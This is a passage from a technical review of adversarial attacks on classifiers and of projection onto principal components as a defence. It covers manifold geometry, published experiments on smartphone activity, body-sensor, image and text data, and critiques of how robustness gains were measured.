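The codimension, d − m, does not appear in these formulas, but it can affect the length of w_off. Hundreds of unused directions don't help an attacker if the weights along them are zero, but training does not automatically make them zero. Each gradient step changes w by a multiple of a training window, which lies on the surface, so w_off keeps its random initial value. If each initial weight has standard deviation σ, the length of w_off is about σ√(d − m). Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually remove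 w_off.

Projection is guaranteed not to shorten the distance only under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the distance is |s(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and projection can increase that sum. Suppose three sensors follow one quantity, so that their clean readings are always in the ratio 3:2:2, and a classifier uses only the first reading, with weight 1. If the score is 1, the attacker has to move that reading by 1. Projection onto the line of clean readings gives the classifier effective weights of 9/17, 6/17 and 6/17. These add up to 21/17, so an attacker who moves all three readings needs to change each by only 0.81, even though the ℓ2 distance rises from 1 to 1.37. The fast gradient sign method and the usual form of projected gradient descent both use ℓ∞ budgets, so whether an experiment finds a benefit could depend on the choice of norm.

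### The tube around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell extend the argument to curved surfaces, with one manifold for each class. They define the decision axis as the set of points that are equally far from their two nearest classes. If the data lie more than ε from this axis, a classifier that uses the axis as its boundary is correct at every point within ε of the manifolds. This holds at any codimension, so a robust classifier exists, and the difficulty is finding it through training.

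Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked copies of its training examples, tries to make the model correct in a ball of radius ε around each of the n training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the share of the tube that these balls fill:

share ≤ C · n · εᵐ / vol(M),  with  C = π^(m/2) · Γ((d − m)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

Here vol(M) is the m-dimensional volume of the manifold, which is length for a curve and area for a sheet. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k. The bound also requires ε to be small compared with the radius of the manifold's bends and the gaps between its parts.

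The dimensions m and d affect the bound mainly through C. With m = 10, C is π⁵ · 6!/11!, or about 0.0055, when d = 22, and about 0.94 when d = 11. If n, ε and the manifold stay the same, reducing the codimension from 12 to 1 raises the bound by a factor of about 170. The 22-number input would need about 170 times as many training points to match the bound for d = 11.

This does not establish that a network with 22 inputs is easier to attack than one with 11. A very small upper bound proves that the balls miss most of the tube, but no upper bound can prove that they cover it. A network can also be correct where no ball reaches. For example, a linear classifier with w_off = 0 gives the right label far from the surface, even though all its training data lay on the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training point,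 are correct throughout the tube if the training points are dense enough on the manifold, and the required spacing does not depend on d.

In their experiments, ordinary networks became steadily less robust to one-step and iterated attacks as the codimension rose. The data were two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, and extra coordinates that were always zero raised the codimension to as much as 500. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same attacked points almost perfectly, but the attacks were aimed at the networks. On a second dataset, made of two parallel planes, networks adversarially trained with a budget of 1 still made errors within that budget, and the changes needed to cause them became smaller as the codimension grew. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, mainly at low codimension.

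They also measured the share of one-step attacks that pointed within 10° of a direction perpendicular to the circle. It was 88% at codimension 1, 97% at 10, 96% at 100 and 93% at 500. For random directions, the shares would be about 11%, 41%, 92% and nearly 100%. Only the results at codimensions 1 and 10 are therefore evidence that attacks favour off-manifold directions.

At codimension 1, however, the only direction perpendicular to a circle is along its radius, which leads straight to the other class. PCA would keep that direction because the two circles together span a plane. An attack can therefore leave the manifold along a direction that separates the classes, which no projection can safely remove.

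### How trained networks come to use these directions

Random starting weights are one source of off-manifold sensitivity. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) argues that they cannot be the main source, because the learned weights are much larger if training runs to convergence. In the paper's model, each input is an m-dimensional signal embedded in d dimensions, plus noise and a small random shift that all examples in one cluster share. Part of this shift points off the manifold. A two-layer network learns to respond to that part because it identifies the cluster, and therefore the label. On clean data this response acts like an added constant, but an attacker can reverse it.

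Haldar and colleagues derive upper bounds on the smallest change needed to cause an error. If the cluster shifts keep roughly the same total length as d grows, the bound on the off-manifold ℓ∞ change falls towards zero, roughly as √(log g / g), where g is the gap d − m. The bound on the ℓ2 change falls only to a constant, which is comparable to the ℓ2 length of an on-manifold attack on the same network.

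The ℓ∞ result therefore comes largely from spreading a change of similar total length over more numbers. The ℓ2 result is less favourable to projection than the paper's main message suggests. If an on-manifold attack of similar length already exists, blocking every other direction increases the length an attacker needs by only a constant factor. Both results are upper bounds on the smallest successful change, so we can compare them only approximately.

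The same researchers tested the effect of the gap on images. They put a plain grey border around pictures of handwritten digits, which raises d without adding information, and networks trained on pictures with wider borders failed under smaller attacks. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. From 64 to 320 pixels a side, d rose from 12,288 to 307,200 while the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of m stayed near 30. At the same ℓ∞ budget, networks with higher-resolution input were easier to attack. The grey border corresponds directly to the constant padding that engineers often add to short time series so that all inputs have the same length.

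Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first moves the decision boundary close to the whole data manifold, then bends it slightly around individual examples, forming shallow dimples that put each example on the correct side. Most of the boundary would then run nearly parallel to the manifold, so the shortest way across it would be perpendicular to the manifold. They observed this process in two- and three-dimensional toy problems. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance dropped in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, but it was already small at the start, so it is weak evidence that the boundary first moves toward the manifold.

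Their comparison of attacks is stronger evidence. For three image datasets, they approximated the manifold near each test image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. They then ran three versions of projected gradient descent, one unrestricted, one restricted to the manifold, and one restricted to directions perpendicular to it.

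The linear formulas predict the results. Let R be the length of an unrestricted attack divided by the length of its on-manifold part. If the network is nearly linear over such short distances, the attack follows w, and R = ‖w‖/‖w_on‖. An on-manifold attack should then need R times the unrestricted distance, and an off-manifold attack should need 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times that distance. Shamir and colleagues measured R and the attack distances separately:

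| Images | R | On-manifold distance, measured | Off-manifold distance, predicted | Off-manifold distance, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5.50 | 5.70 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

*Distances are multiples of the unrestricted attack's distance.*

The agreement is close. By the same formulas, a projection that removed every off-manifold direction without changing the outputs on clean inputs would make adversarial perturbations for these image networks about four to six times longer.

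But the networks do not appear to be unusually sensitive to off-manifold directions. A random change would have an R of about 7 for the digits, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. The measured values are similar except for the digits, where the network was more sensitive along the manifold than expected by chance. The attacker benefits mainly because the images have 24 to 49 times as many input dimensions as the approximated manifold, and small responses along all of them add up.

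### Errors that lie on the manifold

Projection cannot help if the attack never leaves the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues studied two concentric 499-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space and, according to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, concluded that adversarial examples occur on the data manifold. The spheres have codimension 1, and PCA would need all 500 directions to represent them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the training data were too sparse for such a large surface, and that adversarial examples also exist when a model classifies the manifold perfectly. Both findings can be true, because a model may make errors on the manifold, off it, or both.

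Stutz and colleagues found that the usual adversarial examples lie off the manifold. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz's group regarded on-manifold examples as generalisation errors, or ordinary mistakes on inputs that could have come from the test set. If so, the remedy is more training data or a better model. A projection in front of the classifier would not help, because it would leave these inputs unchanged.

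A theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues from 2020 implies that a high intrinsic dimension is a danger in itself. It concerns nearest-neighbour search. The attacker wants to move a data point that is currently the a-th nearest neighbour of some query up to rank b. As Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, restates it, the necessary change, as a fraction of the point's distance from the query, is about

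1 − (b/a)^(1/ℓ)

where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimensionality around the query. For large ℓ this is close to log(a/b)/ℓ, so doubling the local dimension roughly halves the change. Moving the 100th neighbour to 10th place takes 37% of the distance when ℓ = 5, 21% when ℓ = 10 and 4.5% when ℓ = 50. The reason is that in high dimensions most neighbours are at almost the same distance from the query, and a small step is enough to overtake many of them.

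The original theorem stated that any change slightly larger than this amount is sure to succeed. Furon shows that such a change succeeds only with some probability, because the distances between neighbours vary by chance. Furon also derives the full distribution, which closely matched measurements on six large collections of image and web-search vectors.

This result gives no reason to expect a benefit from projection. The attacker moves the point straight towards the query. If the point and the query lie on the same flat surface, so does the whole path, and projection leaves it unchanged. Lowering d while m stays the same does not increase the change the attacker must make.

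It is also the opposite of the dimension-gap result, in which Haldar and colleagues' networks became more robust as m rose with d fixed at 2,000. The dimension-gap result concerns how a trained network responds to directions the data do not use, while this one concerns how closely packed neighbours are within the directions they do use. Anyone who claims that low or high intrinsic dimension causes vulnerability therefore needs to specify what stays fixed and which model is under attack.

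### Tests on language and image models

Two recent lines of work test these ideas at scale, although neither uses time series. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) aims to explain why adversarial training affects different kinds of model differently. It proposes that training with off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training with on-manifold examples improves accuracy on new clean data.

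The design and figures here come from an earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations and divided it by the layer's width. This ratio was lowest in the first layer of image models and text generators, and in the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that turn text into vectors. In layers with a low ratio, adversarial examples tended to lie furthest from the main principal components of clean activations.

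They then trained BERT classifiers against changes to the last layer's activations. The table gives average accuracy under three attacks that replace words in the text.

| Dataset | Standard training | Projection onto an estimated manifold | Adversarial training at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 34.2% | 58.4% | 73.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 8.7% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 8.0% | 35.4% | 75.9% |

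Last-layer training kept clean accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of standard training. On Yelp, robustness to one of the attacks also rose as the training perturbations moved to later layers.

The middle column, which is the closest to the subject here, shows a rival defence that moves last-layer activations back towards an estimated manifold before classification. Projection helped considerably on all three datasets, but less than training did. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated manifold may explain the gap. The link between the training method's success and intrinsic dimension is less certain, because layers also differ in their distance from the output and in how much of the network above them training can adjust, and either difference could affect robustness.

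Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of input dimension in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, covering four network types, four training or defence schemes, four sizes and three datasets. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value at which attacks succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images. As image size increased from the smallest to the largest, this figure for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated images.

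Although the mean squared change per pixel fell, the total ℓ2 length of the attack increased by a factor of about 2.7 for food and 1.3 for the generated images, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. Smoothly enlarging a small image together with its attack would have kept the mean squared change the same and made the attack 6.25 times as long. The high-resolution attacks were therefore much more efficient than enlarged copies, as the theory predicts if they exploit fine detail that small images cannot contain.

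But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not estimate intrinsic dimension, and they trained a separate network at each image size. One of their network types resizes every image to 224 pixels a side before processing it, so the size of its own input never changed. Its figure still fell about 6.5 times on food photographs without any defence. The differences in that case were in the detail of the images and the number of values the attacker controlled. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks causes the trend.

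### Predictions for time series

The linear formula suggests a measurement that a defender can make before projecting anything. Compute the model's gradient at clean windows and find q, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the directions the projection would keep. Projection should then multiply the ℓ2 distance to an error by

1 / √(1 − q)

as long as clean outputs stay the same. The factor is 3.2 for q = 0.9, 1.4 for q = 0.5 and 1.05 for q = 0.1.

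If a network is equally sensitive in all directions, as the image networks roughly were, the factor becomes √(d/m). With m = 10 intrinsic dimensions, the factor is 5.5 for a window of 300 numbers and 1.5 for an input of 22. Projection should therefore help most with signals sampled much faster than they change, with several sensors that record the same motion, and with padded recordings. It should help little with inputs that are already compact.

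Changing the sampling rate is a simple way to test this. If a motion is smooth, recording it twice as often adds readings but hardly any intrinsic dimensions. At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, a model that takes the raw readings as input should become easier to attack, while one that takes only the projected signal should remain about as hard to attack as before.

Projection should help less with share prices. Daily returns vary in almost every direction, and the low-variance directions that PCA removes from log prices contain day-to-day differences that a forecaster may need.

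Removing a direction that the model uses should bring no general gain. Suppose a classifier adds two equally useful features, and a clean window has the value 1 on both. Its score is 2, and its distance to the decision boundary is 2/√2, or 1.41. Without the second feature, both fall to 1. Removing that feature would help windows where it pointed to the wrong label, but a useful feature has few of those. As a projection removes more components, robustness should therefore rise at first, level off, and then fall along with clean accuracy.

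All of this assumes the same classifier before and after projection. Experimenters often train a new model on the reduced features, as in the PCA experiments on smartphone activity data, and the new model may weight those features differently. Rescaling can also undo the benefit. If experimenters rescale each component to a standard deviation of one, a raw change of 0.1 along a component with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes a change of 1 in the model's input. A model that keeps such low-variance components and gives them as much weight as the others may be easier to attack than the original.

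## PCA on smartphone activity data, and the attack that tested it

Testing the geometric account on sensor data with PCA takes little computation, because PCA adds only one matrix multiplication before the model. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues tested it on smartphone recordings of human activity in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017). They computed the principal components of the training data, used the first k as the rows of a matrix B, and trained a new classifier on the k numbers Bx instead of the full input x. At test time, they multiplied every input by the same B.

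Most classifiers already begin with a linear step, so in principle they could learn to ignore the directions PCA discards. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that they don't because ordinary training doesn't optimise for robustness.

### Why low-variance components attract large weights

Their explanation starts from a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Its training penalises large weights. A component along which the data vary little needs a large weight to influence the sum. For all components to have equal influence, the weight on component i must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along it. An ℓ2 attack changes the input most along the components with the largest weights, so it mostly uses the low-variance components.

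For example, suppose a classifier uses two components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and gives them weights of 1 and 10. A window that lies one standard deviation above average on both has a score of 1 + 1 = 2, and its distance to the decision boundary is 2/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.2. Removing the second component lowers the score to 1 but raises the distance to 1, about five times as far. In the earlier case, where two equally useful features had the same variance, removing one shortened the distance. However, once the second component is removed, it can no longer correct windows that the first one puts on the wrong side of the boundary.

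Bhagoji and colleagues checked this on an SVM trained on images of handwritten digits. Many low-variance components did have large weights, and the weights tended to shrink as the variance grew. However, the first component had the largest weight because it lies close to the line joining the class averages. After they retrained the SVM on only the top components, most of the relationship between variance and weight disappeared.

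An SVM's training penalty sets the weight to zero along any direction in which the centred training data do not vary at all. Any gain from applying PCA before an SVM must therefore come from removing directions in which the data vary a little and which the classifier was using, so the argument about directions that real data never use does not quite apply here.

A second experiment on the digits suggests that the gain in robustness doesn't depend on reducing the number of dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues kept all 784 components but multiplied each by a power of its variance, which shrinks the low-variance components relative to the others and makes their information harder for the classifier to use. They call this anti-whitening. Against a one-step ℓ2 attack of length 1.5 on a small neural network, it cut the success rate from 72.4% to 34.4%, while PCA with 40 components cut it to 39.2%.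 Anti-whitening also had the higher clean accuracy, 97.3% against 96.7%.

### What an informed attacker does

An attacker who knows B can treat it as one more layer of the model. If z = Bx, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the original input:

∇ₓL = Bᵀ∇_zL

The attacker computes the gradient for the k components and multiplies it by Bᵀ. The rows of B are perpendicular and have length one, so adding Bᵀv to the input changes the k components by exactly v, and both changes have the same length. Projection therefore does not hide the gradient or weaken a change that lies within the kept components. It helps only if it takes a larger change to cause an error in the classifier trained on those components than in one trained on the full data.

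Bhagoji and colleagues say they intend their defense to increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example, not to make that example hard to compute. They do not regard it as a failure that known attacks still find one.

For a linear SVM, the attacker can compute exactly the smallest ℓ2 change that causes a misclassification, so no other ℓ2 attack on the same inputs is stronger. The attacker uses the distance formula for a linear classifier, replacing the score and the weights with the differences in score and weights between the correct class and whichever other class takes the smallest change to reach.

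The digit experiments show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded on 99% of images when the SVM had no defence. With 80 components, attacks computed on the undefended SVM succeeded on only 2%, but attacks that took the projection into account succeeded on 19.75%. Testing only the uninformed attack would have understated the success rate by a factor of about ten.

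### The activity experiment

For *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2013), Anguita, Ghio and colleagues recorded 30 volunteers who each wore a phone at the waist while walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope each measured three axes 50 times a second. The researchers filtered out noise and cut the recordings into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For every window they computed 561 features, such as averages, correlations between axes and the energy in different frequency bands.

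Bhagoji and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 7,352 windows from 21 of the volunteers and tested it on 2,947 windows from the other nine. They then used the exact method above to attack it, both with and without a projection onto 70 principal components.

| | All 561 features | 70 components |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.67% | 94.37% |
| Attack success rate at ε = 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% |
| Test windows still labelled correctly at ε = 0.5 | 21.9% | 48.8% |
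| Budget for a 90% success rate | 0.65 | 0.93 |

*The third row follows from the first two, because the success rate counts only windows that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.*

The attack needs a budget 1.43 times as large to reach a 90% success rate. The increase is twofold according to the paper's text, but the summary table lists a factor of 1.5 for 60% success, which is closer to 1.43 than to 2. If the SVM had been equally sensitive in all 561 directions and had kept the same weights along the remaining 70, the factor would have been √(561/70), or about 2.8.

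The budgets are small in absolute terms. Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues report in *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset* that every feature lies between −1 and 1. A change of length 0.93, spread evenly over 561 features, moves each by about 0.04, or 2% of that range. Even with PCA, changes of this length make the classifier mislabel nine out of ten windows it would otherwise get right.

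The loss of 2.3 percentage points in clean accuracy adds about 68 misclassified windows to the original total of about 98. Almost all of this loss appears after a few hundred components have been removed. Accuracy is 96.61% with 200 components, 94.60% with 90 and 91.11% with 30. According to *Stacked Generalization for Human Activity Recognition* (2020), 200 components hold 99.75% of the variance in these features, so the other 361 contain almost no variance and, for this SVM, nothing useful. Some other classifiers lose more accuracy from the same reduction. In that paper's tests, a decision tree fell from 86.2% to 79.9% with 200 components, while logistic regression stayed at 96.2%.

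The gain is also modest compared with that of an SVM on digit images. With 80 components, the budget attacks needed to succeed on half the images rose from 0.16 to 0.95, a factor of 5.9. The small neural network for digits gained much less. With 40 components, the budget the Carlini-Wagner attack needed for a 90% success rate rose from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.44, which is almost the same as for the activity data.

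### Could a phone's sensors produce the attacked features?

The attacker in the activity experiment changes the computed features directly. Someone who tampers with the phone's sensors or stored readings can change the features only indirectly, by altering the 768 readings in each window (128 from each of six channels).

Many of the features are tied to each other. *Feature Selection* (2016), the dataset's list of definitions, includes the mean, the standard deviation and the energy of a signal, where energy is the average of the squared readings. These three always satisfy

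energy = mean² + standard deviation²

A channel with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore has an energy of 0.05. If an attacker raises the mean to 0.2 and leaves the other two features alone, no real signal could have all three values, because the energy would have to be 0.08. The mean must also lie between the minimum and the maximum, and the magnitude of the acceleration depends on all three axes. Since neighbouring windows overlap by half, changing one reading normally changes the features of two windows.

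PCA does not enforce these rules, because the relation between mean, spread and energy is curved and the 70 components it keeps span a flat surface. Most points on that surface break the relation slightly, so an attack can stay entirely within the 70 components and still produce features that no motion could have.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the numbers given to a model, from problem-space attacks, which change the real object, in this case the sensor signal. Finding an object that produces a given attacked feature vector is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it often has no exact solution. Changing the object also alters features that the attacker had no reason to alter, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example,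 adding a constant to one acceleration axis to shift its mean also changes its minimum, maximum and energy.

These constraints make an attack harder without ruling it out. Pierazzi and colleagues studied Android malware, where the step from program to features has no gradient at all, and they still produced working apps that evaded a classifier and its hardened version, usually within minutes for each app. Motion features should be easier to attack. Means, energies and frequency bands all change smoothly with the readings, so an attacker can pass the gradient back one step further:

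∇ₛL = Jᵀ Bᵀ ∇_zL

Here s is the signal and J is the matrix of derivatives of the 561 features with respect to the readings. A few features, such as the index of the strongest frequency, change in jumps and would need an approximation. Bhagoji and colleagues did not run this attack, so their budgets of 0.65 and 0.93 have no known equivalent in units of acceleration.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how misleading attacks on processed inputs can be in an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Their network reads two radiation monitors while a crystal rotates in the beam of the Large Hadron Collider, and detects when the crystal is well aligned. Before the network receives a window of readings, software rescales each channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation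 of one, then adds zeros at the front to reach 630 entries. Changing one entry of the rescaled window shifts its mean away from zero, so no signal could have produced the altered window. Fink and colleagues prove that such windows exist however small a change the attacker is allowed to make.

They first attacked the processed windows directly, with the same perturbation limit for every entry, and only 9.5% of the 296 test windows appeared to resist. They then converted the attacked windows back into signals and counted an attack as successful only if the signal stayed within realistic noise limits and still fooled the full system. By that count, 76.7% resisted. The gap comes partly from the noise limits, which require most of the disturbance to be common to both monitors, and partly from the processing.

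Attacks on the wrong space can also miss real errors. In a test that isolated the padding, 71.6% of windows resisted an attack that could alter the added zeros, and the figure rose to 91.9% after the check discarded impossible attacks. An attack that left the zeros unchanged from the start found more real errors, and only 83.8% of windows resisted it. Discarding impossible attacks afterwards therefore does not replace computing the attack through the whole system.

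Realism constraints also weakened attacks on activity recognition from Wi-Fi signals, which change as a person moves through a room. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal perturbations, which apply one fixed change to many inputs. The constraints cut their average success rate from 59.1% to 30.3% on one dataset and from 72.3% to 20.5% on another, with wide variation between models.

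The success rates in the smartphone experiment thus probably overstate how often an attacker who can reach only the sensors would succeed, with or without PCA. It is harder to predict how the ratio of 1.43 would change for such an attacker. If the feature computation already blocks many of the directions that PCA removes, PCA would add less than the experiment suggests. But a small change to the signal could produce an unusual combination of faint features, in which case PCA would still help.

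### Carlini and Wagner's test on digit images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the PCA defence for the digit images as part of a wider test of proposed defences. They trained 26 versions of the same small, fully connected network, with 9 to 784 components. They attacked each version with their own ℓ2 method, adapted to the projection, and measured the average length of the change needed to produce a chosen wrong label.

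The version with 25 components was the hardest to attack, requiring a change nearly three times as long as the version with all 784. This confirms the relative gain that Bhagoji and colleagues reported and makes it look larger, but the two groups measured it differently. Bhagoji and colleagues accepted any wrong label and compared the size of change needed to reach a fixed success rate.

Carlini and Wagner then compared the defended network, a fully connected network using 25 PCA components, with an undefended convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters across its input to look for the same local patterns at every position. The undefended network was more accurate, at 99.5%, and harder to attack.

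That comparison changes two things at once, so Carlini and Wagner ran another that kept the architecture the same. Convolutional filters rely on spatial order, and a list of component scores has none, so they projected each image onto the leading components and rebuilt an image from them before giving it to a convolutional network. With at least 25 components, this network reached 99% accuracy but was no more robust than one given the original images.

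Bhagoji and colleagues had found much the same, with only a marginal gain for a convolutional network. They suggest that PCA removes local information that the network's filters need. Another possible reason follows from their argument about weights. Filters reuse the same few weights at every position, so a convolutional network may be less free to put a large weight on one faint pattern that spans the whole image. PCA would then have less to remove. Neither paper tests either explanation.

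Carlini and Wagner also found a problem with using the digit images as evidence for the geometric account. Earlier work had observed that adversarial digits differ from clean ones mainly in the last principal components. This happens because the pixels around the border are nearly always blank. The last 74 components consist largely of these pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so changing the border is enough to make an attack stand out. The difference disappeared on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

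### What carries over to time series networks

The objection about architecture applies to many time series models. The residual network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked on the UCR archive and the CERN classifier are both convolutional, and they slide their filters along the time axis. To use PCA with such a model, an engineer has to project each window and rebuild a series from the components, as Carlini and Wagner did with images. Their result suggests that this would help little, but it comes from one set of small, centred images. It does not show how sensitive a convolutional network is along the low-variance directions of a motion signal.

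The objection is weaker for the 561 activity features. They have no time order, so convolutional filters have no sequence to slide along, and a linear SVM already labels 96.67% of the windows correctly. The activity data also lack the blank-border artefact, because every window has its full 128 readings. Time series padded with zeros are more like the digits, and the CERN attacks did exploit the padding when nothing prevented them.

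Bhagoji and colleagues compared their defended SVM only with an undefended SVM, so their experiment does not show how the defended SVM ranks against the models an engineer might use instead. A fair test would compare an SVM that reads 70 components of the computed features with an undefended convolutional network that reads the raw accelerometer and gyroscope windows. It would attack both models through the same raw signal, with the same budget.

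PCA may defend detectors of unusual inputs better than it defends classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) worked with images and video and applied PCA to the internal features of autoencoders that learn a single normal class. They argue that such a model only needs to retain what normal data look like, so it can discard far more than a classifier, which must distinguish several classes. They report that PCA combined with adversarial training improved the robustness of all seven detectors they tried.

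*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) also tested PCA as a defence on smartphone activity data, but its attacker tampers with a nearest-neighbour classifier's training examples and leaves the new window unchanged. Reducing the dimension made these attacks less effective on both the activity data and handwritten digits, though accuracy fell more on the activity data than on the digits. The result supports PCA as a defence against tampering with training data, but it does not replicate the 2017 experiment, in which the attacker altered windows after training.

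## Five transformations of body-sensor data under attack

Many models for wearable sensors take raw measurements as input, rather than computed features like those in the smartphone experiment. Engineers tend to transform the measurements first, by dropping channels, smoothing noise or combining correlated channels. Alemany and Pissinou (2022), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, tested how five such transformations affect a model's robustness. At the perturbation budget they highlight, projecting the data onto 11 principal components made their network harder to attack, and everything else they tried made it easier. They conclude that a transformation helps only if it brings the number of features close to the data's intrinsic dimension.

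### The recording and the network

The data come from MHealth, a public collection of body-sensor recordings. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014) page, ten volunteers wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle while they performed 12 activities, from standing still to jumping. The sensors recorded acceleration, rotation, magnetic field and the heart's electrical activity 50 times a second. Alemany and Pissinou used 22 of the 23 sensor channels listed on the page, from one volunteer, over 160,860 time steps, or just under 54 minutes.

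Many details of the set-up appear only in an earlier version of the paper, *The Dilemma Between Dimensionality Reduction and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The network receives a window of 100 successive time steps (two seconds of data), so the input dimension d is 22 × 100 = 2,200. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the window one time step at a time and carries an internal memory forward. It has only two LSTM units. Alemany and Pissinou trained a separate copy for each transformation, with the same settings, and made sure every copy had clean accuracy above 90%.

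That accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Eight of the activities last one minute each, and the other four are sets of 20 repetitions. Even if each set took two minutes, the activities would fill only 16 of the 54 minutes. The rest of the recording is labeled 0, for no listed activity, and the window counts imply that Alemany and Pissinou kept it. If they did, a model that always predicted 0 would be right at least 70% of the time.

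Neighbouring windows also share 99 of their 100 time steps. Alemany and Pissinou used 85% of the windows for training and 15% for testing. If they split the windows at random, nearly every test window had a near-copy in the training data.

### Five ways to transform the readings

**Principal component analysis.** Alemany and Pissinou applied PCA to the 22 readings at each time step and kept 6, 11 or 18 components. This projection combines channels but does not reduce the number of time steps, so a window with 11 components still contains 1,100 numbers.

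**Low-variance selection** drops the channels that vary least and leaves the others unchanged. Alemany and Pissinou kept 11 channels, which together account for 91.1% of the total variance.

**Random-forest selection.** A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained with some randomness. This method scores each channel by how much it helps the trees distinguish the activities, and keeps those that score above average. Here it kept nine channels, all of which low-variance selection had also kept.

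**Candlestick charting.** Traders use candlesticks to summarise a stretch of prices by its first, last, highest and lowest values. Alemany and Pissinou summarised every 20 readings of a channel the same way. If an acceleration starts at 0.2, peaks at 0.9, dips to −0.3 and ends at 0.4, those four numbers replace all 20 readings, so the network's input no longer shows whether the peak came before the dip.

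**Exponential moving average.** Also common in finance, this replaces each reading with a running average that gives recent readings more weight:

x′(t) = α·x(t) + (1 − α)·x′(t − 1),  with  α = 2/(c + 1)

Alemany and Pissinou set c to 20, so each new reading has a weight of about 0.095. A disturbance that changes sign at every reading shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while a constant shift eventually passes through in full.

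The two methods from finance also shorten the networks' input from 100 steps to 5. Five candlesticks still cover two seconds of data, while five moving-average steps cover only a tenth of a second, although each average retains traces of earlier readings. The moving-average window has 110 numbers, against 2,200 for the untransformed baseline. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.80 therefore allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4 in the moving-average window and 37.5 in the baseline window, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

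### The results

The attack was a white-box version of the Carlini-Wagner method that keeps every number within ε of its clean value and counts any wrong label as a success. Alemany and Pissinou ran it with ε up to 1. They report the ε at which it reached a 30% success rate, and the change in robustness relative to the baseline at ε = 0.80.

| Transformation | Features | Clean accuracy | Budget for 30% success | Change in robustness at ε = 0.80 | Implied attack success at ε = 0.80 |
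|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 22 | 97.93% | 0.51 | – | 41% |
| PCA, 11 components | 11 | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% | 31% |
| PCA, 18 components | 18 | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% | 59% |
| PCA, 6 components | 6 | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% | 66% |
| Random-forest selection | 9 | 96.11% | 0.13 | −31.71% | 54% |
| Low-variance selection | 11 | 91.32% | 0.15 | −65.85% | 68% |
| Candlesticks | 22 | 92.78% | 0.11 | −60.98% | 66% |
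| Exponential moving average | 22 | 96.48% | 0.51 | −7.32% | 44% |

*The last column is an inference from the column before it, explained below. The other figures are as published.*

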